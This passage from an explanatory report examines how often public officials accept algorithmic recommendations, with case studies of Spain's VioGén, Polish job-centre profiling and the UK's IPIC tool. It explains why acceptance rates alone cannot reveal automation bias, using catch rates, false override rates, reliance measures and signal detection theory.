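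Explanations have had mixed results. They did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, and they had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, but cites several studies in which people were less likely to follow wrong advice when told how uncertain the model was. Explanations may also make decisions fairer, as they did in a parole experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). That experiment measured automation bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI, but that rate, like an acceptance rate, means little without the participants' accuracy.

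Zerilli and colleagues found emerging evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a risk tool's relatively low accuracy counteracts some automation bias. But the European professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, despite being warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Everyone who used the generic model received that warning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the model even more without it.

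Some designs force people to pay attention, such as by requiring a step before they can accept the output. Zerilli and colleagues report that researchers have proposed such designs as an alternative to explanations, but that users may like a system less the more attention it demands. Training is harder to assess. The West Point cadets seemed better calibrated than the public in their use of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that their training might be the reason, but did not test this.

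Working conditions matter too. *Computer Says No* (2021), which reviews research on decision support, reports that people show less automation bias when they have less to keep in mind, and that those who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* says that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely on a tool too much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Participants in these experiments typically had a few dozen short cases and a few dollars or euros at stake. Officials might check less than these participants did if they have a long queue of cases, or more if they expect to defend their decisions at a hearing.

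### What an agency would need to measure

The most direct measure of harmful deference is how many extra mistakes officials make because they saw a wrong recommendation. An agency could measure this by taking cases in which the recommendation was wrong and the file contained information that contradicted it, then comparing the error rates of officials who saw the recommendation and similar officials who decided the same cases without it.

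The comparison with officials who don't see the recommendations matters because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that officials in two agencies each see 100 wrong recommendations to refuse a benefit, and each group accepts 40. Both groups override 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations, which is their catch rate. In the first agency, unaided officials wrongly refuse 35 of the same claims, so the tool adds only 5 mistakes. In the second, unaided officials wrongly refuse 5, so the tool adds 35. Only the second agency has a serious problem with deference, though the first may need better investigators.

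The agency should make the same comparison for correct recommendations, because a tool that leads officials into 35 mistakes may also prevent several hundred. Officials who reject everything would have a perfect catch rate, but their false override rate, the share of correct recommendations they override, would be 100%. An agency needs to find out whether its staff would defer as much to a human adviser only if it is thinking of replacing the tool with one.

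If an agency can't spare officials for a separate group, it could ask each official to record a decision before she sees the recommendation, and count how often she then changes a right answer to a wrong one. This would probably slightly overstate how well officials decide unaided. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who answered before seeing each score gave better first answers than those who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases.

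## How often do public officials follow algorithmic recommendations in practice?

Few agencies publish how often their officials accept an algorithm's recommendations. Most figures come from researchers, journalists and campaigners, and the best-known are very high. Spanish police reportedly keep about 95 per cent of the risk scores that their software assigns to victims of domestic violence, and Polish job centres kept about 99 per cent of the categories that their software assigned to unemployed people. But the Spanish figure seems to come from a single 2014 study, and the Polish one misses clerks who got the category they wanted by changing the answers they typed in.

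### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to help police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer interviews her, checks police records and other evidence, and answers a few dozen set questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. A formula weights the answers and assigns her a level of risk. At the highest level police may guard her around the clock, while at the lowest they mainly make follow-up calls. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025), the system's official protocol, reports more than 7,115,000 assessments of over 831,500 women since 2007.

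The New York Times reported in 2024 that, according to officials, police accept VioGén's scores about 95 per cent of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) gave the same figure and attributed it to a 2014 study. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, names the study's author as Zurita Bayona. He may have been close to the system's designers, since González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas list a Jorge Zurita Bayona among their collaborators in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the Interior Ministry's book on VioGén.

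The officials who spoke to the newspaper may have had a newer count, or they may have been repeating the old one. If it was the old one, the figure describes a formula that police no longer use. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, of the risk that the man would kill the woman, which could raise her score automatically. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. After the change, officers may have had less reason to raise scores by hand.

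The 95 per cent figure is also ambiguous. Eticas says in one place that the score stays unaltered 95 per cent of the time, and in another that 95 per cent of officers chose not to alter it. If the figure refers to scores, every officer may still have changed one occasionally, but if it means that 95 per cent of officers never changed a score, the other 5 per cent made all the changes and most women had no real chance of having an officer change theirs. The first reading is more likely, because AlgorithmWatch refers to cases rather than officers.

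AlgorithmWatch also describes an override as an officer raising the score by hand. If officers could only raise scores, they had to accept any score they thought too high, and nobody could raise a score already at the maximum. Those forced acceptances would push up the overall acceptance rate. The share of low scores that officers raised would be more useful, because a score that is too low leaves a woman without protection.

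Even a 5 per cent override rate, applied to all the assessments since 2007, would mean that officers had changed about 356,000 scores. The ministry could compare outcomes for the women whose scores officers changed with outcomes for similar women whose scores they left alone. The comparison would have to account for the extra protection a woman gets when her score goes up.

### What happened to women with low scores

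According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The New York Times, about 8 per cent of women whom VioGén put at negligible risk later reported being harmed again, as did 14 per cent of those at low risk. A low score means that another attack is unlikely, so some low-risk women would be attacked even if the scores were accurate, and these figures aren't quite error rates. Judging the scores would also require the rates for women at medium, high and extreme risk. The figures also exclude women who were attacked again but didn't go back to the police.

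López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, and his team measured its accuracy in 2017. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a woman who is attacked again than to one who isn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch, so when comparing a woman who was attacked again with one who wasn't, it ranked them the wrong way round roughly a fifth to a third of the time. That left officers plenty of room to improve on the scores if they had relevant information that the formula didn't use. These figures don't show whether they did so in the 5 per cent of cases they changed.

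The homicide figures are also hard to interpret. Men killed 990 current or former partners in Spain between 2007 and the newspaper's investigation. VioGén had scored 247 of the victims, but the ministry would not disclose their scores. The Times found scores for 98 victims in a judicial agency's reports, and VioGén had rated 55 of them (56 per cent) at negligible or low risk.

About 83 per cent of active cases in 2024 were classed as facing little risk, so even a useful score could leave many of the deaths in the low-risk group. If the share was the same in earlier years, women with higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones, which suggests that the score carries some information. The true difference in danger may be larger, because police gave the higher-risk women more protection. But the 98 cases are not a random sample, and the results for 2014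 were much worse. According to a leaked document, 14 of the 15 women murdered that year after reporting their attacker had been rated as low or unspecified risk.

The ministry objected that homicide victims' scores are a poor guide to VioGén's effectiveness, because some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. These objections are reasonable, but the ministry could meet them by publishing the scores and listing such cases separately. It also credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 per cent of cases to 15 per cent. The system may well have caused some of that fall, but a comparison over time can't separate its effect from that of other changes in policing and the law.

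The Times reports that in January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer worked through 35 questions, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband was released the next day and killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and neighbours who had heard her scream said that nobody interviewed them. The officer may have failed to collect evidence against the rating rather than ignored it. That would be automation bias in the strict sense only if the officer stopped looking because the computer had supplied an answer.

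The police acceptance rate also doesn't measure how judges use the scores. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked for a restraining order after her husband punched and choked her. The judge refused, citing her negligible VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. An officer's decision to leave a score unchanged can therefore affect both the protection police provide and a judge's ruling.

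In January 2025 the government introduced an updated system, VioGén 2. The software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Agencies can share information more easily, and some women get a personal protection plan. The system now has four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with compulsory protective measures, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de Seguimiento Integral en los Casos de Violencia de Género* (2026).

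Removing the lowest level should guarantee every woman in the system at least the measures for low risk. It could also raise future acceptance rates without officers becoming any more deferential, because officers who would once have raised a score from negligible to low no longer need to.

### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave job centres a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The first was for people who needed little help, and the second for people who might find a job through training or subsidised work. The third was for people with serious difficulties, who in practice were offered very little. The program took eight facts, such as age and sex, from the person's registration. A clerk then asked another 16 questions and chose each answer from a fixed list. The program added up the points and proposed a profile, which the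 clerk could accept or change.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks changed the program's result in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research put the share of corrected profiles higher, but below 4 per cent. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Clerks had to justify their choice only if it differed from the program's.

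Job centre staff rarely overruled the profiling algorithm, even when they were critical of it. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) point to government policy and the way the job centres were run as reasons why staff so rarely overruled it. They also point to clerks who worked around the program without openly correcting it.

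The workarounds made the official rate of disagreement lower than the true rate, but nobody knows by how much. A clerk had to choose a person's main obstacle to finding work from 22 options, and a different choice could produce a different profile. If she disliked the profile she expected, she could choose an obstacle that led to the profile she wanted and then accept it. The log would show an acceptance, although she had in effect made the decision herself. To detect this, an agency would have to save each version of the answers and check whether clerks had edited them after seeing a result.

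No one could say how many of the accepted profiles were right, either. Under the law, help was meant to be "appropriate" to each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. It had not tested whether the profiles predicted who would find work. In 2015 it raised the target for the second profile to 70 per cent, which it estimated would affect the category of more than a tenth of the unemployed. That adjustment probably moved more people between profiles than all the clerks' overrides did.

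The ministry studied the overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite four of its evaluations from 2014 and 2016, including one on the reasons for changing a profile. But the ministry fought to keep the scoring rules secret, and the campaign group Panoptykon obtained them only after going to court. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified what personal data the tool could use.

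Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of temporary leave. The Spanish press has reported that staff disagree with it in 3.2 per cent of cases, a similarly low rate. This is weaker evidence than the Polish figures, and comparing them would require the underlying count and a definition of "disagree". Prison staff also supply the answers from which RisCanvi calculates its result, so they too may settle some disagreements before the tool produces a result.

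### A British tool without a public rate

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends the next step in a person's case, such as preparing to remove them from the country or letting them report to the authorities online. A caseworker accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. No acceptance rate for IPIC appears to be public, but information requests have revealed how the choice is set up.

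Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group, draws on the tool's training manuals. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a menu, while one who accepts it need not explain anything. For several types of case, caseworkers have 5 days to reverse an acceptance and 20 days to reverse a rejection. The group argues that these features push staff towards acceptance. In an earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, the group asked what would stop officials with heavy backlogs from rubber-stamping the output.

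In a dispute over a group's information request, the Home Office said there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects", according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024). It said it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

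Choosing a reason for a rejection from a menu takes little time, and the purpose given in the manuals, finding faults in the rules or the data, is sensible. But a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other records so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. That extra work remains even without a target. And because the Home Office collects reasons only for rejections, it has no comparable record of why staff think the tool is right. Under the ICO's own guidance on AI, reviewers should be able to explain why they accept a recommendation as well as why they reject one.

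An acceptance rate would help to show how strongly officials are pushed towards accepting recommendations, and the Home Office can probably calculate one. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) has a section on management reports. According to Privacy International, managers can generate reports on all activity in the tool for periods of up to six months and filter them by type of recommendation. The system keeps each recommendation for at least five years.

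Nobody in this dispute asked the Home Office how often staff accept the tool's recommendations, so the department has not refused to release that rate. The request's seven parts covered matters such as training materials and how often the department tests the tool. The department withheld some details, arguing that migrants could use them to avoid enforcement, and the regulator agreed. That argument would be weaker for an acceptance rate, which does not show how the tool ranks people.

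The department also said it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. If those checks compare recommendations with the full case file, the department could also use them to calculate an error rate. The Home Office did not say what the checks involve or what they have found.

Information requests can reveal some of the figures needed to calculate how often officials follow a tool's recommendations, as they did for a second Home Office tool. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. The Home Office disclosed that it carried out 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, and said it used the tool in every case during that period. The only other figure needed for an acceptance rate is the number of recommendations that reviewers followed. The department says it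 stopped using the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it saved effort, but Privacy International cites a May 2024 letter that still refers to an automated recommendation.

### Where officials do disagree

Officials do not always follow algorithmic recommendations. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, using a tool that scores the family's risk. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, used the fault to test whether staff noticed the errors.

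They found that the tool influenced staff, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. An acceptance rate for the whole period would have combined cases with correct and incorrect scores, and so hidden that staff overrode incorrect scores more often, which was their most valuable contribution.

A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the score the tool should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score could have been a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. The study shows that staff noticed some computing errors, but not that they would notice a flaw in the model itself, which would affect correctly calculated scores too.

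Allegheny's staff also had information that Spanish police often lack. They heard the caller's allegations and could check the family's records themselves, so a software fault did not affect all their information. A Spanish officer types in the answers from which VioGén calculates its score. If a frightened woman plays down the violence, her answers mislead the officer and distort the score, so the officer has no obvious reason to disagree with it. This may explain some of the difference between the two places better than how much staff trust computers.

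Green's review found that American judges also override their tools regularly, and that these overrides usually make decisions worse. There is no single American override rate for pretrial decisions because jurisdictions use different tools and attach different recommendations to the same level of risk.

Override rates in probation work need particular care because they can overstate how often officers disagree with the score. An officer may place someone under closer supervision than the score suggests because she has judged the case differently, or because her agency's policy requires it for everyone convicted of a certain offence. Both count as overrides, so an office with many compulsory ones could have a high override rate even if its officers never questioned a score.

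### Comparing the figures

| Tool | What is known about acceptance | What counts as an override | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | About 95% of scores kept; 2014 study, repeated by officials in 2024 | Raising the score by hand, according to AlgorithmWatch | A study, then journalists and auditors |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland, 2014–2019 | Just over 99% of profiles kept in early statistics; over 96% in later research | Changing the proposed profile, but not changing the answers behind it | Researchers and campaigners using official data |
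| RisCanvi, Catalonia | About 97%, on press reports | "Disagreeing" with the tool | Newspapers |
| IPIC, United Kingdom | No known rate | Rejecting a recommendation | Information requests, which revealed the design only |
| Child-welfare screening, Allegheny County | Staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones | Departing from the score on the screen | Researchers with access to the county's data |

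Ranking these tools by how much their users defer would be a mistake. Polish clerks chose among three profiles and Spanish police among five levels of risk, so the police could make more small adjustments. The Polish clerks could also change a result without overriding it. The table also doesn't show how often each tool was right.

The tools in the table probably aren't typical of government tools either. Journalists and campaigners investigated VioGén after women had died, and the Polish and British systems because they seemed unfair to people with little power. Officials may treat less controversial tools quite differently, but there is little public data on those.

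## Why can the acceptance rate alone not reveal automation bias?

Suppose two benefit offices use the same tool, which recommends paying or refusing each claim. Each office decides 1,000 claims, and the tool's recommendation is correct for 900 of them. Officials in each office accept 950 recommendations and override 50. Both offices could therefore publish an acceptance rate of 95 per cent, the figure usually quoted for the Spanish police.

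In Office A, all 50 overrides correct wrong recommendations, but officials accept the other 50 wrong ones, so 5 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. In Office B, officials override 50 right recommendations and accept all 100 wrong ones, so 15 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. The tool alone would have been wrong in 10 per cent of cases, so the overrides halved the error rate in Office A and raised it by half in Office B.

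### The arithmetic

Let a be the tool's accuracy, c the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officials override) and f the false override rate (the share of right recommendations that they override). The override rate, R, and the share of final decisions that are wrong, E, are then:

R = (1 − a)c + af

E = (1 − a)(1 − c) + af

The term (1 − a)c is the share of all cases in which officials override a wrong recommendation, af is the share in which they override a right one, and (1 − a)(1 − c) is the share in which they accept a wrong one. In Office A, c is 0.5 and f is 0, so R and E are both 0.05. In Office B, c is 0 and f is 50/900, or about 0.056, so R is again 0.05 but E is 0.15.

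If an agency publishes only a and R, its readers have one equation with two unknowns. The offices in this table all use the same tool and have the same acceptance rate, 95 per cent.

| Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Catch rate | False override rate | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Office A) | 0 | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 25 | 25 | 25% | 2.8% | 10% |
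| 5 (overrides chosen at random) | 45 | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 0 (Office B) | 50 | 0% | 5.6% | 15% |

Combining the two formulas gives the range of possible results:

E = (1 − a) + R − 2(1 − a)c

If every override replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, officials' error rate is the tool's plus the override rate, R, and if every override corrects a mistake, it is the tool's minus R. The final error rate therefore always lies within R of the tool's. (Officials who override more cases than the tool gets wrong can't reach the lower limit, because some of their overrides must be mistakes.) *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same range in terms of accuracy. The range can be very wide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example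 in which the tool is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its recommendations. Anything from 33 to 100 per cent of their decisions could then be right.

Officials improve on the tool only when more than half of the recommendations they override are wrong. This is hard when the tool is good. In the example, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so officials must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one. Officials who overrode 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only 5 per cent of the right ones would still do worse than the tool, because they would fix 40 errors and make 45 new ones.

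The acceptance rate becomes somewhat informative once readers know the tool's accuracy. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an office that overrides 5 per cent must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones. An office that overrides more than 20 per cent must be making things worse, because even if it corrects every error, it also overturns more right recommendations than wrong ones. *Man and machine* mentions a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. If those were yes-or-no recommendations and the tool was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the judges' overrides must have caused more errors than they fixed.

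An agency that also knows its final error rate can work out both unknowns for yes-or-no decisions:

c = (1 − a + R − E) ÷ 2(1 − a)

f = (R + E − 1 + a) ÷ 2a

All three inputs must come from the same cases and use the same reference decisions, which are often hard to get. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, an error of one percentage point in E changes the catch rate by five percentage points.

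Schoeffer and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments. In one, by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right 67 per cent of the time, participants accepted 86 per cent of its recommendations, and about 62 per cent of their final decisions were right. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that participants had overridden wrong advice in 4.1 per cent of all cases and right advice in 10 per cent. The catch rate was therefore about 13 per cent and the false override rate about 15 per cent, so participants were no better at picking out the AI's mistakes than if they had overridden advice at random. In another experiment, participants accepted only about 60 per cent of the advice and did slightly better than the AI, partly because it was right just 57 per cent of the time.

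Small samples can also mislead. Suppose that a tool is right in 60 of 100 cases and officials override five of its recommendations at random. They will be right more often than the tool if at least three of those five were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of this at 31 per cent. A small office with a high acceptance rate could therefore seem to be adding value even if its staff cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

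### What would the officials have decided unaided?

Office A's catch rate of 50 per cent doesn't prove automation bias, because its officials might have made the same mistakes without the tool.

Suppose officials write down a decision on each claim before seeing the tool's recommendation. In the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, 60 of their first decisions are right, but only 50 of their final decisions are. They have given up 10 right answers after seeing the recommendation. In the 40 cases where their first decision was wrong, they had already made the tool's mistake on their own. If 98 of their first decisions had been right and they still ended up with 50, they would have given up 48.

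Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that use the first decision. Researchers generally call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the AI at first disagree and one of them is right:

- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps a right answer after the AI contradicts it. For Office A it is 50/60, or 83 per cent, in the first version and 50/98, or 51 per cent, in the second.
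- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person gives up a wrong answer after the AI offers the right one. If Office A's officials at first got 200 of the other 900 claims wrong, they must have corrected all 200, because all 900 final decisions were right. Their score is 100 per cent.

On the first version's figures, deferring to the tool causes 10 mistakes and prevents 200.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. Among those who received no explanation of the advice, relative self-reliance was 72 per cent and relative AI reliance was 30 per cent. This means they switched to the AI's answer about 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 30 per cent when it was right. These nearly equal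 rates suggest that people rarely changed their minds, whether or not the advice was right, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group saw which words had influenced the AI, and switched 31 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 39 per cent when it was right. This group seemed better at telling right advice from wrong, but the improvement was only just statistically significant.

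Researchers disagree about which cases count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used the older definition, in which anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied on it. By that definition, Office A's over-reliance rate is 50 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only people who at first disagreed with the AI, which makes Office A's rate 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent, in the first version. If an agency published an "over-reliance rate" without saying which definition it used, readers could misread it by a factor of three.

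The narrower count is suited to measuring whether the tool misleads officials, but it leaves out the 40 claims that the officials and the tool both got wrong. Those claimants still received wrong decisions, which the human check did not prevent.

Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, which is the acceptance rate. Raees and Papangelis point out that this figure doesn't show whether relying on the AI was appropriate. Twenty experiments used lay people, and 20 had participants decide before seeing the advice. Few agencies ask their officials to do that, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick with an answer once they have given it.

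Some wrong recommendations also give officials no sign that they are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a tool's mistakes are random, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average. An acceptance rate of 100 per cent would then be ideal, and a catch rate of zero would not be evidence of automation bias.

### Accepting too often, or accepting in the wrong cases

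Training officials to trust a tool less makes sense if they accept too many recommendations, but it helps much less if they accept about the right number in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these problems.

Guo and colleagues distinguish between "reliance loss", which comes from accepting too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss", which comes from choosing the wrong cases to override. A simplified version of this distinction can be applied to the two offices. A perfect official would override only the 100 wrong recommendations. Anyone who overrides only 50 must leave at least 50 errors, so both offices lose at least 5 percentage points of accuracy by accepting too often. Office A loses no more than that, but Office B loses another 10 points because it overrides in the wrong cases.

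Their full method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who can still be wrong. This decision-maker has the same case information, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Like Schemmer's measures, the method calculates reliance only from cases where the person and the AI disagree. It also weights each error by how much worse the chosen answer was likely to be than the other, so a poor choice between two equally unreliable answers hardly counts.

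Guo and colleagues used the method to re-examine three experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a general warning to be more sceptical would probably not have helped much.

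In another, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal acceptance rate, but were slightly worse at telling when to accept the AI's advice. This makes the case for having officials decide first less clear, although that arrangement worked best in Green and Chen's experiment. In the third, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by sometimes choosing a person's answer over the AI's.

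Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar separation. The signal here is a wrong recommendation, and the official's job is to detect it. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and her criterion measures how much evidence she needs before she overrides:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½[z(c) + z(f)]

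The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is infinite for shares of 0 or 1, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to each count of overrides and 1 to each total. With that correction, d′ is about 3.3 for Office A and −1.0 for Office B. An office that chose its overrides at random would score about 0. The criterion is positive for both offices (1.6 and 2.1), so both are reluctant to override.

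Such reluctance can be sensible. The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold, which equals the odds that a recommendation is right if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Officials using the example's tool should override it only when the evidence in the file is at least nine times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of advice-taking, in which leaning towards acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. A low d′ doesn't prove a bad attitude either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed screens and too little time among the reasons why people miss the signs of an error.

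Recommendations can also shift the kind of mistake people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some explored evidence from the AI without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in this respect from people with no AI. Participants who knew more about the task were just as affected by recommendations.

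If fraud investigators reacted the same way, they would accuse more innocent claimants and miss fewer guilty ones, but the agency's accuracy would stay the same. This wouldn't necessarily be worse, because people without AI in the experiment were very cautious about saying yes, and the recommendations moved them towards a more even balance. Whether an agency should want that depends on how bad it thinks a false accusation is.

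### Cases that are not all alike

Real caseloads are more varied than those of the two offices, and this can make officials look more discerning than they are. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 claims are simple and the tool gets only 20 of them wrong, while it gets 80 of the 200 complicated ones wrong. In Office C, officials accept every recommendation on the simple claims and override 50 at random on the complicated ones, of which 20 were wrong and 30 were right. Across the whole caseload, their catch rate is 20 per cent and their false override rate about 3 per cent, so they seem to be six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Among the complicated claims, both rates are 25 per cent. The officials know which claims are complicated but can't tell which recommendations on them are wrong, and their overrides raise the error rate from 10 to 11 per cent.

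Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on judges in Virginia, where following the risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. The judges prevented some of that harm by departing from the tool, but they also sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Averages can hide differences between judges too. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm and others did worse, apparently because the better ones made better use of information the algorithm lacked.

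**Unequal harm.** Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and that the tool's 100 errors are 50 of each. If Office A catches all the wrongful payments but none of the wrongful refusals, the remaining harm is 50 × 10 = 500. If Office C's overrides all turn refusals into payments, it is left with 30 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful payments, and the harm is 30 × 10 + 80 = 380. Office C therefore does less harm than Office A, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes. To show this, an agency would have to report the catch rate and false override rate separately for recommendations to pay and to refuse. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest scores that penalise accepting bad advice more than rejecting good advice, but those would not distinguish a wrongful refusal from a wrongful payment.

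**More than two options.** A Polish clerk who rejected the wrong profile still had two others to choose from, and could pick another wrong one. If officials replace only a share s of the errors they catch with the right answer, the final error rate becomes:

E = (1 − a)(1 − cs) + af

If Office A found the right answer for only 30 of the 50 errors it caught, 7 per cent of its final decisions would be wrong instead of 5. Overrides help only if officials correct more errors than they introduce. Readers can also no longer work out c and f from the totals, because s is a third unknown.

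**Partial modifications.** In many of the Michigan cases, an official who kept the finding of overpayment but dropped the finding of fraud would have accepted a correct part of the recommendation and overridden a wrong one. Counting the case as an override would hide the correct acceptance, so the agency would do better to score each part separately. Where the recommendation is a number, such as an amount to repay, an official may settle on a figure between the tool's and her own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't suit such cases, because it assumes people choose one answer or the other. The agency could instead measure how far the tool's figure and the final figure each were from the correct amount.

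**Tools that only flag or rank.** A tool that flags suspicious claims doesn't recommend a decision, so an official who investigates a flagged claim and clears it hasn't necessarily overridden the tool. She should also treat flagged and unflagged claims differently. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy is to require less evidence to confirm a problem when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. An official who finds fraud more readily in flagged claims may therefore be using the flag correctly. She would be relying on it too much if she required less evidence than the tool's accuracy justified. For a tool that only ranks cases, the agency could compare the problems officials find by working down the tool's list with those they find in the same number of cases they pick themselves.

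## Why is it hard to tell whether an AI-assisted decision was right?

The imaginary benefit offices were easy to compare because we knew from the example which recommendations were wrong. A real agency has to find that out, and the evidence it needs depends on the kind of decision.

Sometimes a decision can be checked against a later event, such as whether a defendant released before trial turns up to court or whether a released prisoner reoffends. But a bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Likewise, a new attack on a woman whom VioGén rated low-risk doesn't by itself prove the rating wrong.

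Other decisions depend on a legal test. An asylum seeker qualifies as a refugee if she has a "well-founded" fear of persecution. Officials must examine both what she said at interview and what is happening in her country, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group. Later events don't show whether her fear was well-founded, because a woman who goes home after a refusal and comes to no harm may still have had good reason to be afraid.

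When software writes text for officials, reviewers judge it by the quality of that text. The UK Home Office, for example, uses AI to summarise asylum interviews, and a reviewer can check whether a summary is faithful to what the claimant said. But an official can still wrongly refuse a claim after reading a faithful summary, or decide correctly after reading a faulty one.

### Defendants who stay in jail

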